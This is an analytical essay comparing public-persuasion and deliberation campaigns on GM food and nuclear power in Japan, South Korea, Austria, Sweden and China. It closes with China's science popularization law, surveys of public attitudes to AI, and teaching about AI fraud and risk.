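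Vermont's law changed acceptance and gave shoppers a new choice. It did not improve discernment, because the label "produced with genetic engineering" does not distinguish a well-tested crop from a badly tested one. It also gave shoppers no way to influence which crops farmers planted, except by refusing to buy. The choice was still a real gain, because people who object to GM food on religious grounds or dislike the seed companies can avoid it without having to show that it is harmful.

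### Teaching the biology

Public campaigns mix facts with reassurance, so it is hard to tell which of them people respond to. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues tested the facts separately in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019). Surveys in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands had already found that people who knew more about GM technology liked it more, even after accounting for general scientific knowledge. The researchers then ran a five-week experiment with American undergraduates. Those who learned the science behind genetic modification ended with more favourable attitudes, were more willing to eat GM food and saw it as less risky.

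This study is the best evidence for the deficit model in the GM dispute, because the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves instead of finding people who already had it. It also agrees with the survey evidence that knowledge of the specific subject matters more than general scientific knowledge. But students on a five-week course are a captive and unusually attentive audience, and they did not have to deal with a regulator that had kept test results secret.

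The experiment measured approval and knowledge but could not show whether the students had become better judges of individual crops, because it gave them no bad crop to reject. One could have come from the 1990s, when a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed, then abandoned the project after tests showed that the beans could trigger reactions in people allergic to nuts. A course on genetics ought to help students see why that bean needed an allergy test and why a virus-resistant papaya raises different questions. If they came out equally relaxed about both, the course would have increased their acceptance without improving their judgment.

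Some people may never take such a course because they think they don't need it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people in the United States, France and Germany how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then tested them with true-or-false science questions. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* is both the title of their 2019 paper and its main finding. The same pattern appeared for gene therapy but not for climate change, where political loyalty seems to matter more. The researchers suggest that teachers may first have to help such people notice the gaps in what they know.

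Campaigners could easily misuse this finding. It concerns the most extreme opponents, while most opposition in the British and Chinese surveys was milder. It is also a correlation, so it cannot show that ignorance caused anyone's opposition. Someone who scores badly on a genetics quiz may still be right that the ministry hid its test results.

Supporters can be overconfident too. *Understanding the Factors Driving Consumers’ Willingness to Pay for Gene-Edited Foods* surveyed Chinese citizens about gene editing, a newer technique that can change a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones. People who thought they knew a lot about genetics were more favourable to the food, while those who scored well on a genetics test were less favourable. The relationship between test scores and attitudes was not a straight line, and the survey does not show which came first. But on these figures, a campaign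 could raise approval by making Chinese consumers feel better informed without teaching them anything, while actually teaching them might lower it.

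## What did campaigns on nuclear power achieve?

Chinese officials could license GM corn while the public was still sceptical, because no town had to agree to host it. A nuclear reactor needs a site and, in practice, often the consent of a mayor, a governor or a local assembly. Governments that wanted reactors therefore put a lot of money and effort into winning people over. Japan ran campaigns whose goal was public approval. Austria in 1978 and South Korea in 2017 let citizens decide whether to go ahead with reactors on which work had already begun, and the Austrians decided against it.

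### Japan pays for confidence

Nine regional electricity companies in Japan spent 2.42 trillion yen on publicity between fiscal 1970 and 2011, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *9 utilities spent 2.4 trillion yen to sell public on nuke power*. The newspaper describes this as spending to promote nuclear power, but its figures come from company accounts that seem to combine all advertising, so the nuclear share is uncertain. Still, the companies were regional monopolies, so they did not need advertising to win customers from rivals. Their annual spending was about 20 billion yen until the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979, passed 40 billion after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and reached about 100 billion in the mid-2000s.

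Customers paid for the campaign, because the companies could include publicity in the costs that determined electricity prices. The industry ministry stopped most of this practice only in March 2012. An advertising agency employee told the newspaper that the money was meant to win the media's support. An official of the largest company, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), denied this. The allegation is plausible, but the newspaper does not identify any story that an editor dropped.

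Japan Press Weekly's *35.8 billion yen budget allotted to advertise N-energy* (2011) reports that the state also budgeted 35.87 billion yen for fiscal 2006 to 2010, which paid for magazines, newspaper advertisements and symposiums in reactor towns. The figure comes from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, which opposed the policy.

Some of the publicity targeted families and schools. *‘Safety Myth’ Left Japan Ripe for Nuclear Crisis* (Onishi, 2011) describes a public relations building near a plant on the Sea of Japan, where the White Rabbit from *Alice in Wonderland* laments that energy is running out and a robot Dodo recommends nuclear power as clean, safe and, with reprocessing, renewable. The article, as quoted in Truthdig's *Japan’s Nuclear ‘Safety Myth’*, also reports that politicians pushed through government-mandated textbooks favourable to nuclear power. In 2010 the government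 issued supplementary school readers which told pupils that Japanese plants could withstand large earthquakes and tsunamis. It withdrew them after the Fukushima accident the following year.

The campaign won limited approval. In a 2009 government survey, about 60 per cent of respondents wanted Japan to promote nuclear power, but more than half said it made them uneasy. Many people evidently accepted the policy without fully believing the assurances.

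### Filling the hall

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. That summer another utility, Kyushu Electric, admitted that a manager had asked employees of its affiliates to send supportive emails to a television programme about nuclear power. The industry ministry appointed an outside panel to find out whether officials had helped stage other events.

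The panel's *最終報告書* (*Final Report*, 2011) covers 41 meetings and draws on 148 interviews. The panel found that officials had made improper requests to utilities before five sets of meetings between 2005 and 2008. Four sets were about a plan to run ordinary reactors on fuel containing plutonium recovered from spent fuel, and one was about earthquake safety. The law did not require these meetings, but the utilities needed the consent of prefectures and towns, and everyone involved saw a successful meeting as an important step towards getting it.

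Most of the requests came from the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the regulator. Before a symposium on the Genkai plant in 2005, one of its managers told Kyushu Electric to send its people to give their opinions. At least 96 of the 626 people who attended were company employees or associates. Before the Ikata symposium in 2006, the same manager told Shikoku Electric that its supporters could read from a prepared text. The company gave 29 people sample questions and opinions, and it had asked ten of the 15 audience members who spoke to do so. For meetings about the Onagawa plant, the manager wanted utility supporters in every block of seats, so that favourable comments would seem to come from all over the hall.

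One company, Chubu Electric, partly refused. It began drafting questions for a 2007 symposium on its Hamaoka plant, but stopped when someone at the company objected that staging questions was completely unacceptable. It still encouraged its staff to attend and asked about ten residents to say honestly what they thought.

In July 2011 five other utilities told the ministry they had found no evidence that they had tried to plant opinions, according to Eco-Business' *Japan watchdog tried to plant views at nuclear forum*. Two months later the panel concluded that officials had pressed three of the five, and that all three had asked people to attend or speak.

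Japanese officials had worried that opponents would do all the talking because most residents were too shy to speak. The organizers of Britain's GM debate found that open meetings do have this problem, and the British board recruited ordinary people to check its results. The Japanese officials instead secretly recruited supporters. In all four disputes over plutonium fuel, the local authorities gave their consent within about seven months of the symposium. Any leader who relied on the meeting to judge local opinion had been misled.

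The ministry responded in October 2011 by formally reprimanding two officials and giving four others a milder warning. It also banned officials from asking utilities for supporters and promised a code of conduct and a board of outside advisers.

### How reassurance weakened preparation

The Japanese parliament's own commission on the Fukushima accident interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also gives the clearest evidence of how a publicity campaign can make a technology more dangerous.

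In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, began revising its guidelines on disaster prevention to match new international standards. Its members knew that officials had repeatedly assured residents that nuclear power was safe. They feared that new protective measures would alarm those residents and turn them against the plutonium fuel plan, which officials were promoting at the staged symposiums. The revision was still unfinished when the tsunami struck.

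The regulators had also committed themselves so firmly to the claim that plants were safe that they were reluctant to write new rules, which would suggest that the old ones had been inadequate. The companies resisted too, because new rules could interrupt their reactors' operation and help people who sued them. Measures against severe accidents were therefore largely voluntary, and covered internal causes such as operators' mistakes but not earthquakes or tsunamis.

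The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator kept no records and told the public nothing about its assessments of the plant's tsunami defences or its instructions to reconsider them, so even a well-informed citizen could not have found out that the defences were in doubt.

The commission then surveyed people who had fled, and about half of the 21,000 households it wrote to replied. Fewer than 15 per cent of respondents had received evacuation training for a nuclear accident, and fewer than 10 per cent had been told that one was possible. When the government ordered people within three kilometres of the plant to leave, only a fifth of the host town's residents knew there had been an accident. About half the residents of Namie, a nearby town, fled at first to places with high radiation,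 because the government was slow to publish its measurements.

A separate panel appointed by the government blamed a "myth of nuclear safety", according to Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*. *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* argues that this myth made it taboo to question safety standards. These accounts suggest that officials came to believe their own publicity. The parliamentary commission's evidence only partly supports that explanation, because officials who had discussed the tsunami risk for years cannot have thought an accident impossible. Officials who reassure the public can find it hard to correct themselves even when they know better, because they would have to admit that they misled everyone.

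The staged meetings are evidence against the broader explanation that the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave in his preface, where he blamed Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority. If residents had been that obedient, officials would not have needed to pack the hall to balance the critics.

Governments could repeat this mistake with AI. A ministry that has taught the public for years that a medical AI system is safe will be embarrassed to announce a drill for the system's failure.

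### South Korea, from promotion to a vote

In 1992 the South Korean government set up a foundation to build public support for nuclear power, known for some years in English as the Korea Nuclear Energy Promotion Agency. Much of its money came from a levy on customers' electricity bills. The agency ran advertisements, exhibitions, training for teachers and competitions for schoolchildren. It did not solve the government's main problem, which was where to put nuclear waste. In 2003, after a decade of the agency's work, a plan for a waste site in Buan county set off months of protest. Residents organized their own vote, in which more than 90 per cent rejected the site, and the government abandoned the plan.

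A document on South Korea published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications contrasts the government's old approach, which it calls "decide-announce-defend", with its next attempt. In 2005 the government offered a large package of money to whichever area showed the most support for a waste site in a local vote. The city of Gyeongju won, with almost 90 per cent in favour. Residents could refuse, which was new. But the vote measured how much they wanted the money as well as what they thought of the risk, and it is weak evidence of how well they understood either.

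South Korea's President Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were already 28.8 per cent complete. He instead handed the decision to a forum of citizens and promised to respect its recommendation, according to the newspaper Aju Daily. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-controlled company building the reactors, suspended work for three months. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* puts the expected cost of the delay at about 100 billion won ($88 million).

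The independent committee that ran the forum telephoned about 20,000 people and then chose 500 at random, with a mix that reflected the population, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). It also balanced the group by people's opinions on the reactors. Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, records that 478 of the 500 came to the orientation day in September and 471 stayed until the final vote in October.

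Participants received a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote two chapters, one on the procedure and one on the science and history of nuclear power, and each side wrote a chapter making its case. Experts from both sides gave lectures and answered questions, and participants then argued in small groups. They had only about two weeks with the sourcebook before the final three-day session, a short time to study reactor safety, electricity prices and waste.

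The participants' average score on eight factual questions about nuclear power rose from about three at the orientation to about six at the end. The table shows how their opinions changed, in percentages.

| | Resume construction | Stop construction | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone survey | 36.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 |
| Start of the final session | 44.7 | 30.7 | 24.6 |
| End of the final session | 57.2 | 39.4 | 3.3 |

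When the committee then asked everyone to choose a side, 59.5 per cent voted to resume construction and 40.5 per cent to stop it (Jung 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

The forum's main effect was that undecided people reached a decision, in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. Among people who had already made up their minds in the first survey, 57 per cent wanted to resume construction, and at the end the figure was 59 per cent. Scores on the factual questions doubled but the balance of opinion hardly moved, as one would expect from the weak link between knowledge and attitudes in older surveys.

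The same final survey offers better signs that the forum improved people's judgment. In it, 53.2 per cent said that South Korea should reduce its use of nuclear power, while 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. Many participants must have wanted to finish these two reactors but build fewer in future. That position is more careful than either campaign's, though nobody tested whether participants had become better at spotting false claims about reactors.

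The result also went against the sponsor's declared policy, which makes it hard to dismiss the forum as staged. Moon accepted the result, and construction resumed. Within days the cabinet confirmed that it would drop plans for six more reactors, citing the majority in favour of reducing nuclear power. That decision had a weaker mandate, because the forum had spent its time on Shin-Kori rather than on national energy policy as a whole.

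In The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, a reporter active in civic movements objects that democratic procedures do not guarantee good decisions, and that Moon was also using the forum to end a controversy. Both points are fair, but they apply equally to an ordinary cabinet decision, and ministers, unlike the forum's participants, seldom have to read a chapter written by the opposing side before they decide.

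The forum had one lasting effect on oversight. Since 2018, groups of ordinary citizens have observed the construction of the two reactors and proposed policy changes, Kim Yong-woo reported in Asia Economy when a fifth group began work. The company building the reactors held that group's inauguration ceremony, so the observers may not be fully independent.

Critics did not trust the arrangements for a later forum, in which a government committee consulted residents in 2020 about expanding a store for spent fuel at the Wolseong plant. Civic groups from the neighbouring city of Ulsan boycotted the process, according to Asia Economy's *Review Committee*, and the committee then had to defend itself against accusations of distorting the result. Panel members from around the plant voted heavily in favour, but without the critics there was no good way to tell whether the panel had heard the strongest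 arguments against expansion.

### Austria invites its critics in

Austria approved its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, in 1969. According to the House of Austrian History's *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*, debate about its dangers began only in 1976, when construction was well advanced. That autumn Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government launched an information campaign built around public discussions where scientists spoke for and against nuclear power.

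The sociologists Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Pollak found in *The Politics of Participation and the Nuclear Debate in Sweden, the Netherlands, and Austria* (1977) that the government had hoped the campaign would settle the controversy, but it spread the controversy instead. Opponents had been scattered and little known, and the discussions gave them an audience and public standing. Small local groups also started public discussions of their own, wrote to newspapers and demonstrated, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. By 1978 opponents had two national umbrella organizations, according to Stockinger (1998), who helped to coordinate one of them.

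Austria's conservative People's Party, which had approved the Zwentendorf nuclear plant when in government, withdrew its support in 1977. Kreisky then called a referendum, which he expected to win, according to *Before the referendum* on the plant's website. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against opening the finished plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes. The trade unions and employers had backed the government, and *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes the result as a defeat for all three. The next month parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity, and the plant never opened.

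The vote does not prove that well-informed Austrians rejected nuclear power. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the House of Austrian History says that this made People's Party members especially active against the plant. The margin was so small that a few voters who wanted to get rid of Kreisky could have decided the result. (He stayed, and won a larger majority six months later.) Still, the campaign gave opponents of the plant a real chance to make their case, and the government accepted the result.

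### Sweden's study circles

In 1974 Sweden tried something more ambitious, using its long-established study circles, in which about ten adults meet regularly to learn about a subject, usually through an association linked to a party, a trade union or a church. The government paid these associations extra to run circles on energy and nuclear power. Around 80,000 people took part, and the circles reported their views to the government. The associations prepared their own study material, so no single sponsor controlled what people read.

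According to Nelkin and Pollak, the reports showed continued uncertainty and ambivalence. The circles produced neither the support for nuclear power that some politicians had hoped for nor a clear rejection. That may well have been a reasonable response to the evidence, since specialists were still arguing about waste and reactor safety. Participants were not randomly assigned to the circles, so we can't tell how much the discussions changed opinion. The participants had learned a good deal, but they had no say when parliament approved an expansion to 13 reactors the following year.

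Swedish opponents of nuclear power gained a say through an election and a referendum. Nelkin, in Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, explains that the Centre Party took up their cause and that the issue helped to bring down the Social Democratic government in the 1976 election. After Three Mile Island, the Social Democrats called a referendum, partly to keep the subject out of the next election campaign. Voters chose between three options in March 1980. The winning option, with about 39 per cent, allowed Sweden to complete and use 12 reactors. It narrowly beat an option that would have closed the existing reactors within ten years. All three options promised that Sweden would eventually give up nuclear power, so people who wanted to keep it permanently had no option to vote for. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline, but Sweden was still running six reactors long after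 that.

### China's protests

China's Nuclear Safety Law, in force since 2018, requires operators to teach the public about nuclear safety, for example by opening plants to visitors, working with schools and building exhibition halls. It also provides for consulting the public on major nuclear safety questions that affect them. The law followed two disputes in which official assurances had failed.

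In July 2013 the city of Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, gave residents ten days to comment on a planned uranium fuel complex worth 37 billion yuan (about $6 billion). The comment period was part of a "social stability risk assessment", in which officials estimate how likely a project is to cause unrest. Officials insisted that the complex would be safe. Hundreds of people marched through the city, and the next day the government cancelled the project.

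In August 2016 thousands of people protested in Lianyungang, in Jiangsu province, after learning that their city might host a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. The city suspended its work on the site within days. Lianyungang has had a large nuclear power station, Tianwan, since the 2000s, so many residents were used to living near reactors, but they did not accept a reprocessing plant, which they had heard very little about. Their opposition is hard to call ignorant, since reprocessing carries different risks from generating electricity.

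Surveys around the Tianwan plant had already shown that acceptance of nuclear power was fragile. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents near a nuclear power plant in China* (2013), by the environmental scientist Lei Huang and colleagues, compared samples of residents interviewed before and after the accident. It examined knowledge, trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit as separate influences on acceptance. Residents rated the risk as limited before Fukushima and as great afterwards, and acceptance fell significantly, especially among those living closest to the plant. The accident gave them no new information about Tianwan's own reactors, but it showed that confident assurances could be wrong.

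Researchers often ask whether knowledge or trust better predicts acceptance of nuclear power, and officials tend to treat the answer as advice on which of the two to build. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in *Perception of Hazards* (2000), which covered many technologies and activities, that trust was closely related to people's judgments of a hazard when they knew little about it, but not significantly related when they knew more. If this also holds for nuclear power in China, a survey in which trust predicts acceptance better than knowledge may only show that the public has been told little. Building trust would then raise approval without helping people judge a nuclear plant.

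### Who chose the material, and who could refuse

The cases differ in who controlled the information, what critics were allowed to do, and what would have happened if the public had said no.

| | Who chose the material | What critics could do | Could the public refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's symposiums, 2005–08 | Ministry, regulator and utilities | Speak from the floor, against recruited supporters | Only if local leaders withheld consent |
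| Sweden's study circles, 1974 | The associations that ran them | Prepare material and join in | No |
| Austria, 1976–78 | Government, then both sides | Debate other scientists in public | Yes, by referendum |
| Jiangmen, 2013 | Officials | Send in comments | Not formally, but protest stopped the project |
| Shin-Kori, 2017 | Committee, with a chapter by each side | Write, lecture and answer questions | Yes, the president had promised to respect the result |

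In 1996, residents of the Japanese town of Maki, in Niigata prefecture, voted on a planned nuclear power station in a local referendum. About 61 per cent voted against it, and the utility eventually dropped the plan. National publicity had not decided the question there, and because residents could reject the plan, they had good reason to study it before voting.

Refusal also depends on how much a country has invested in nuclear power. Nelkin argues in Resources that only countries without a national nuclear industry, such as Austria and the Netherlands, remained free to renounce the technology. Governments that had invested heavily in their own industry became its most active promoters. Investment does not explain everything, though, because West Germany and France both had nuclear industries and depended on imported energy. German opponents could use the courts and the state governments,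 and they held up the whole programme over the question of waste. In France the courts, parties and local governments gave opponents no influence over policy, and the government built its reactors on schedule.

These countries also differed in wealth, electoral systems and luck, and a handful of cases cannot show which arrangement mattered most. Still, Sweden's study circles suggest that balanced material is not enough if nobody has to act on what people conclude. Austria suggests that it is worth giving the public a way to refuse, even when some people use it to express unrelated grievances.

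A sponsor should not take public approval as proof that people are satisfied with what they have been told. After Three Mile Island, more than 75 per cent of French poll respondents said that a similar accident could happen in France and that the authorities would not tell people the truth about it. Yet 45 per cent wanted the nuclear programme to continue and 37 per cent opposed it, a slightly better result for the government than before the accident. Nelkin notes that few people expected to be able to influence the policy.

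## What does China's popularization system teach the public about AI?

China's teaching about reactors rests on the Nuclear Safety Law, but AI comes under the broader law on science popularization, which the legislature rewrote in December 2024, expanding it from 34 articles to 60. Wang Ting (2025), in *The Era Value, Goal Orientation and Implementation Strategies of the Revised Law*, counts 38 uses of the word "state", up from 16. Nearly everyone with an audience now has a duty to popularize science, including schools, research institutes, technology companies, newspapers, and the managers of airports and docks.

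### Understanding, recognition and support

Article 3 places popularization under the "comprehensive leadership" of the Chinese Communist Party and directs it towards the economy, public health and the country's rise as a scientific power. Article 4 gives it the same importance as innovation. Article 51 requires publicly funded, non-secret science programmes to include popularization tasks.

Two articles bear directly on AI. Under Article 31, the state spreads new technologies through every social group and guides people to understand and use them "correctly", to create a good environment for applying them. Article 32 allows the state to organize whatever popularization its major new-technology projects need, within the limits of the secrecy laws, to increase the public's "understanding, recognition and support".

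Commentators have tended to drop the word "may" from Article 32. Wang Ting writes that the state should organize popularization for such projects, and Wang Manxi (2025) writes in *Revised Law to Boost Science Popularization*, an English-language report on a briefing by officials, that the state needs to arrange it. The word matters to anyone hoping to use Article 32 to get information, because a ministry that tells people nothing about a surveillance project does not breach the article.

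The article also makes no provision for people who understand a project and conclude that it is a bad idea. Zhang Zhimin (2025), of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, comes close to raising this in a policy analysis of the revised law. Zhang notes that big projects are expensive, take years and sometimes have unforeseeable effects, so officials cannot avoid public supervision and questioning. But Zhang treats this as a reason to popularize the projects, and the law provides no procedure for answering the questions. Article 7 gives citizens a right to take part in popularization activities, but the law gives them no right to see a project's test results or to be heard before work begins. Other Chinese laws, including the one on nuclear safety, do provide for some consultation.

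Articles 35 and 36 require popularization to be lawful and scientific and to contain nothing false or erroneous. The state monitors what people publish, and online platforms must act at once when they find users spreading false information. Under Article 54, officials can issue warnings, confiscate illegal earnings and discipline those responsible. Guangdong province's plan of September 2026 adds live monitoring of online popularization and makes whoever publishes a claim responsible for it, according to 观点新媒体's *广东印发科学素质纲要实施方案* (2026).

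The rules are partly sensible, since they cover a company that oversells its chatbot as well as a blogger who promotes a fake cancer cure. They work badly on questions that divide specialists, because "erroneous" can come to mean any view the authorities reject.

Article 33 is more promising for oversight. It has the state teach people how to prevent and respond to natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Japanese officials avoided this kind of teaching about nuclear reactors. Chinese officials could use the article to prepare the public for the failure of an AI system that runs a hospital or a power grid.

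### The scale and the test

Xinhua's *China reports rising investment in science popularization in 2024* (2026) puts popularization funding that year at 22.22 billion yuan (about $3.19 billion), or roughly 16 yuan per person. About 2.21 million people worked on popularization full-time or part-time. They gave 1.44 million lectures to more than 2 billion participants, a total that must count attendances because it exceeds China's population. Funding rose by 9.8 per cent in 2025, to 24.4 billion yuan, according to 光明网 (Guangming Online), a state-run news site.

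These totals measure reach, but Article 38 also requires the state to measure citizens' scientific literacy. China does this better than many governments because it tests people instead of asking how well informed they feel. The China Association for Science and Technology, the official federation of scientific societies, has run the survey since 1992. 环球网's *我国基本具备科学素质的公民比例达44.07%* reports that 40 of the 100 points are for scientific knowledge and 20 each are for scientific methods, "scientific spirit and thought" and the ability to apply science. A person needs 70 points to count as scientifically literate.

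In 2025, 16.74 per cent of people aged 18 to 69 reached that mark, and 49.02 per cent were at least "basically" literate (肖, 2026, *《全国科普事业发展报告（2026）》在京发布*). The threshold for basic literacy was 55 points in the previous survey.

Zhejiang was the first province where more than 20 per cent of residents counted as scientifically literate. Some people have asked why the share is so low when most of the province's young people go on to higher education. In 潮新闻's *公民科学素质破20% 居省区第一* (2026), the provincial official Long Aimin replies that a degree certifies specialist knowledge, while the survey measures whether people think critically, understand new technology and can judge its effects on society. A test of those abilities would come close to measuring discernment, but a person who knows all the facts can pass this survey with half marks on everything else.

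The same article describes a man in his seventies who came to a village science museum to learn to use image-recognition software so he could tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones before picking them. The head of the museum offers this as an example of scientific literacy entering daily life, but it is also rather alarming. When Australian researchers tested three mushroom apps in 2023, the best identified only about half the specimens correctly, so knowing when to distrust the app could save the man's life.

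The literate share rose by 1.23 points in 2024 and 1.37 points in 2025. The survey cannot show how much of this came from popularization. Gao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Current Situation and Characteristics in the Development of Scientific Literacy of Chinese Citizens*, report that 27.73 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 passed in 2024, compared with 4.74 per cent of those aged 60 to 69. The survey covers 52 years of age, and each year the oldest year group leaves and a new one enters. If the year groups were equal in size and scored like the rest of their age bands, this exchange alone would raise the national share by

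(27.73 − 4.74) / 52 ≈ 0.44 points a year

That is about a third of the recorded rise, and it would happen without any lectures. Some of the rest may come from adult education or the internet. The researchers also added topics from social science and traditional Chinese culture to the 2024 test, though they say its results remained comparable. To isolate the effect of popularization, researchers would need something like the staggered switch to new politics textbooks.

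Literacy and approval did not always rise together, although the deficit model predicts that they would. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of people who agreed that science and technology would create more opportunities for later generations fell from 89.0 to 84.6 per cent, though one question over one year is thin evidence.

### What people said about AI

The 2024 survey was the first to include a set of questions on AI. *精准施策，弥合人工智能素养鸿沟* (*Targeted measures to close the AI literacy gap*; Yan and Hu, 2026), an essay published in the *Guangming Daily* on 3 December 2026, used the results when they were more than two years old. Respondents had answered before most people in China had heard of the chatbot DeepSeek. The number of people using generative AI in China then more than doubled, from 249 million in December 2024 to 602 million in December 2025.

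*Chinese Citizens' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full analysis, which covers 15,149 people and ten questions. Only 12.5 per cent said they understood AI fairly or very well, while 83.2 per cent were confident in China's development of AI. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 48.4 per cent were equally hopeful and worried, 31.6 per cent were more hopeful, and 9.5 per cent were more worried.

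The share of the public that counts as understanding AI depends on whether the middle answer is included. Another 46.6 per cent chose that answer, saying they understood AI to an ordinary degree. Gao and colleagues include them and report that 59.1 per cent understand AI. These figures rest on self-assessment, which seems unreliable here. Of all respondents, 64.2 per cent said they could use AI skilfully in their daily work, but only 56.3 per cent used it at least sometimes. So at least 7.9 per cent claimed skill with something they rarely or never used.

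The confidence figure is also easy to misread because the question was about China's progress in the field. Someone could be sure that Chinese companies will build excellent AI and still fear what employers or the police will do with it.

Rural and urban residents differed in an interesting way. The table gives percentages.

| | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Understood AI fairly or very well | 11.8 | 13.0 |
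| Did not understand it at all | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| Used it often or always | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Very confident in China's AI development | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| Expected AI to replace their job | 48.7 | 38.1 |

Tang and colleagues describe rural people as having low knowledge, high trust and high anxiety, and suggest that they rely on state policy where they lack knowledge. This is plausible, but nobody asked rural people why they were confident. Older people show a similar pattern. A third of people in their sixties did not understand AI at all, yet 34.2 per cent of them strongly agreed that it was a good thing, compared with 19.9 per cent of people under 30. Yan and Hu see a risk of blind trust among older people.

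University graduates were more likely than people with only primary schooling to say they understood AI (28.0 against 7.2 per cent) and to want it as part of work and life (82.4 against 70.2 per cent). The comparisons by residence and age went the other way, with villagers and the elderly reporting less understanding but more approval. A sponsor who wanted only approval might therefore conclude that neither group needs lessons about AI.

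None of the ten questions covered safety, privacy, errors or who should be held responsible for them. In one, 70.8 per cent agreed that AI was a good thing because it could help people finish their work or do housework. Respondents who thought AI could help in these ways but didn't think it was a good thing had no good way to answer. The researchers also tended to assume that people who expected AI to replace jobs feared this. Yan and Hu even describe the 44.9 per cent of industrial workers who gave a neutral answer on jobs as anxious or waiting to see.

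*A Study on Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) drew instead on comments from the Chinese social media platforms Weibo and Toutiao. The commenters worried mainly about technical security, the effects on society, and how AI is governed and regulated. Online commenters are not typical of the public, and censors remove some of what they write, but they did raise regulation, which the official questions did not cover.

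Some people may also have hesitated to admit doubts about the nation's progress, since an official body ran the survey and about a third of respondents answered at home in front of an interviewer. The other two thirds followed a link in a text message, and people who open such links probably like technology more than most. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but weighting by age and schooling cannot fully correct for this. Economists who surveyed Beijing students with a method that hid individual answers found little sign of self-censorship, though farmers in their sixties may be more cautious. The next survey could easily use the same method.

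The 2025 survey repeated some questions on AI. In *Structural Characteristics and Development Trends of Chinese Citizens’ Scientific Literacy*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2026) report that awareness of AI is gradually improving, and they list its increasing social acceptance among the survey's good news.

### The 90 per cent target

The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 90 per cent by 2030. Yan and Hu argue that meeting this target depends on citizens as well as on chips and models. They say AI literacy makes workers more productive and helps society recognize risks, defend rights and take part in governance.

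In practice, the second half of that argument gets much less support. The adoption target has a number and a date, but Yan and Hu mention no equivalent for people's ability to judge an AI system. They do propose adding regular tests of AI literacy to the existing survey. That would be a large improvement if the tests included some bad systems for people to reject.

Other advice from the same institute leans towards persuasion. Tang and colleagues recommend that industry associations and companies tell workers stories of people working successfully with machines, to reduce "misunderstanding" and build confidence about their careers. But 47.0 per cent of people with only primary schooling expected AI to replace their job, and some of them are probably right. The team also suggests that young people use AI in volunteering and competitions to strengthen their belief in its positive value. The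 same list includes clear labels on AI products that affect personal data or jobs, and a platform for public complaints and suggestions. The platform could give people a channel for their judgments if somebody had to act on the submissions.

### Fraud, misuse and loss of control

Risk does appear in Chinese teaching about AI, but mostly as something that users can avoid through good habits.

In May 2026 four government departments published their annual plan for digital skills. For the first time it gave AI literacy its own heading, with three tasks: using AI in education, training AI specialists, and spreading the knowledge and use of AI. None of the three task headings mentions risk, though courses under them may well cover it.

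Schools have a similar emphasis. The national education plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for AI teaching at every stage of schooling, according to the *People's Daily* article *人工智能进课堂，如何学得更好* (2026). More than 500 schools serve as bases for AI education. In Wen and Zhang (2026), *教什么？怎么教？*, one headteacher says the aim is to learn from a young age to master AI, so that the country has a reserve of innovators. But the education ministry's 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools by themselves and forbid pupils to hand in AI-written text as their own work.

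The most practical teaching is about fraud. Yan and Hu want centres for older people to stage mock scams in which criminals use AI to copy a relative's face or voice. This part of the system is probably the most likely to improve discernment, because it gives people practice at a task with a definite right answer. Trainers could easily test it by mixing fake calls with real ones, which would also show whether people had started to distrust genuine calls from their families.

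For a national cybersecurity week in September 2026, Guangming Online ran popular articles on deepfakes, the limits of virtual companions and the hidden environmental impact of digital technology. These topics go beyond fraud, but the dangers described all come from criminals, careless users or electricity use.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. This is a different kind of risk because personal habits do not protect anyone from it. Citizens can only support or oppose the rules that developers work under, so teaching that concentrates on careful use has no obvious place for the subject.

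When Chinese popularizers do discuss the idea of an "AI threat", they may dismiss it. At the leading forum on popularization, held in Beijing on 20 September 2026, Gong Ke, who heads a national institute for AI strategy, said that AI is a tool and that there is no evidence it can evolve by itself. Guangming Online reports in *AI重构科学范式，全民科学素质如何跟上时代步伐？* that he divided the risks into errors that come from the technology, such as invented facts, and harms that come from misuse, such as forgery and over-reliance. He said the public should neither worship AI nor panic over it.

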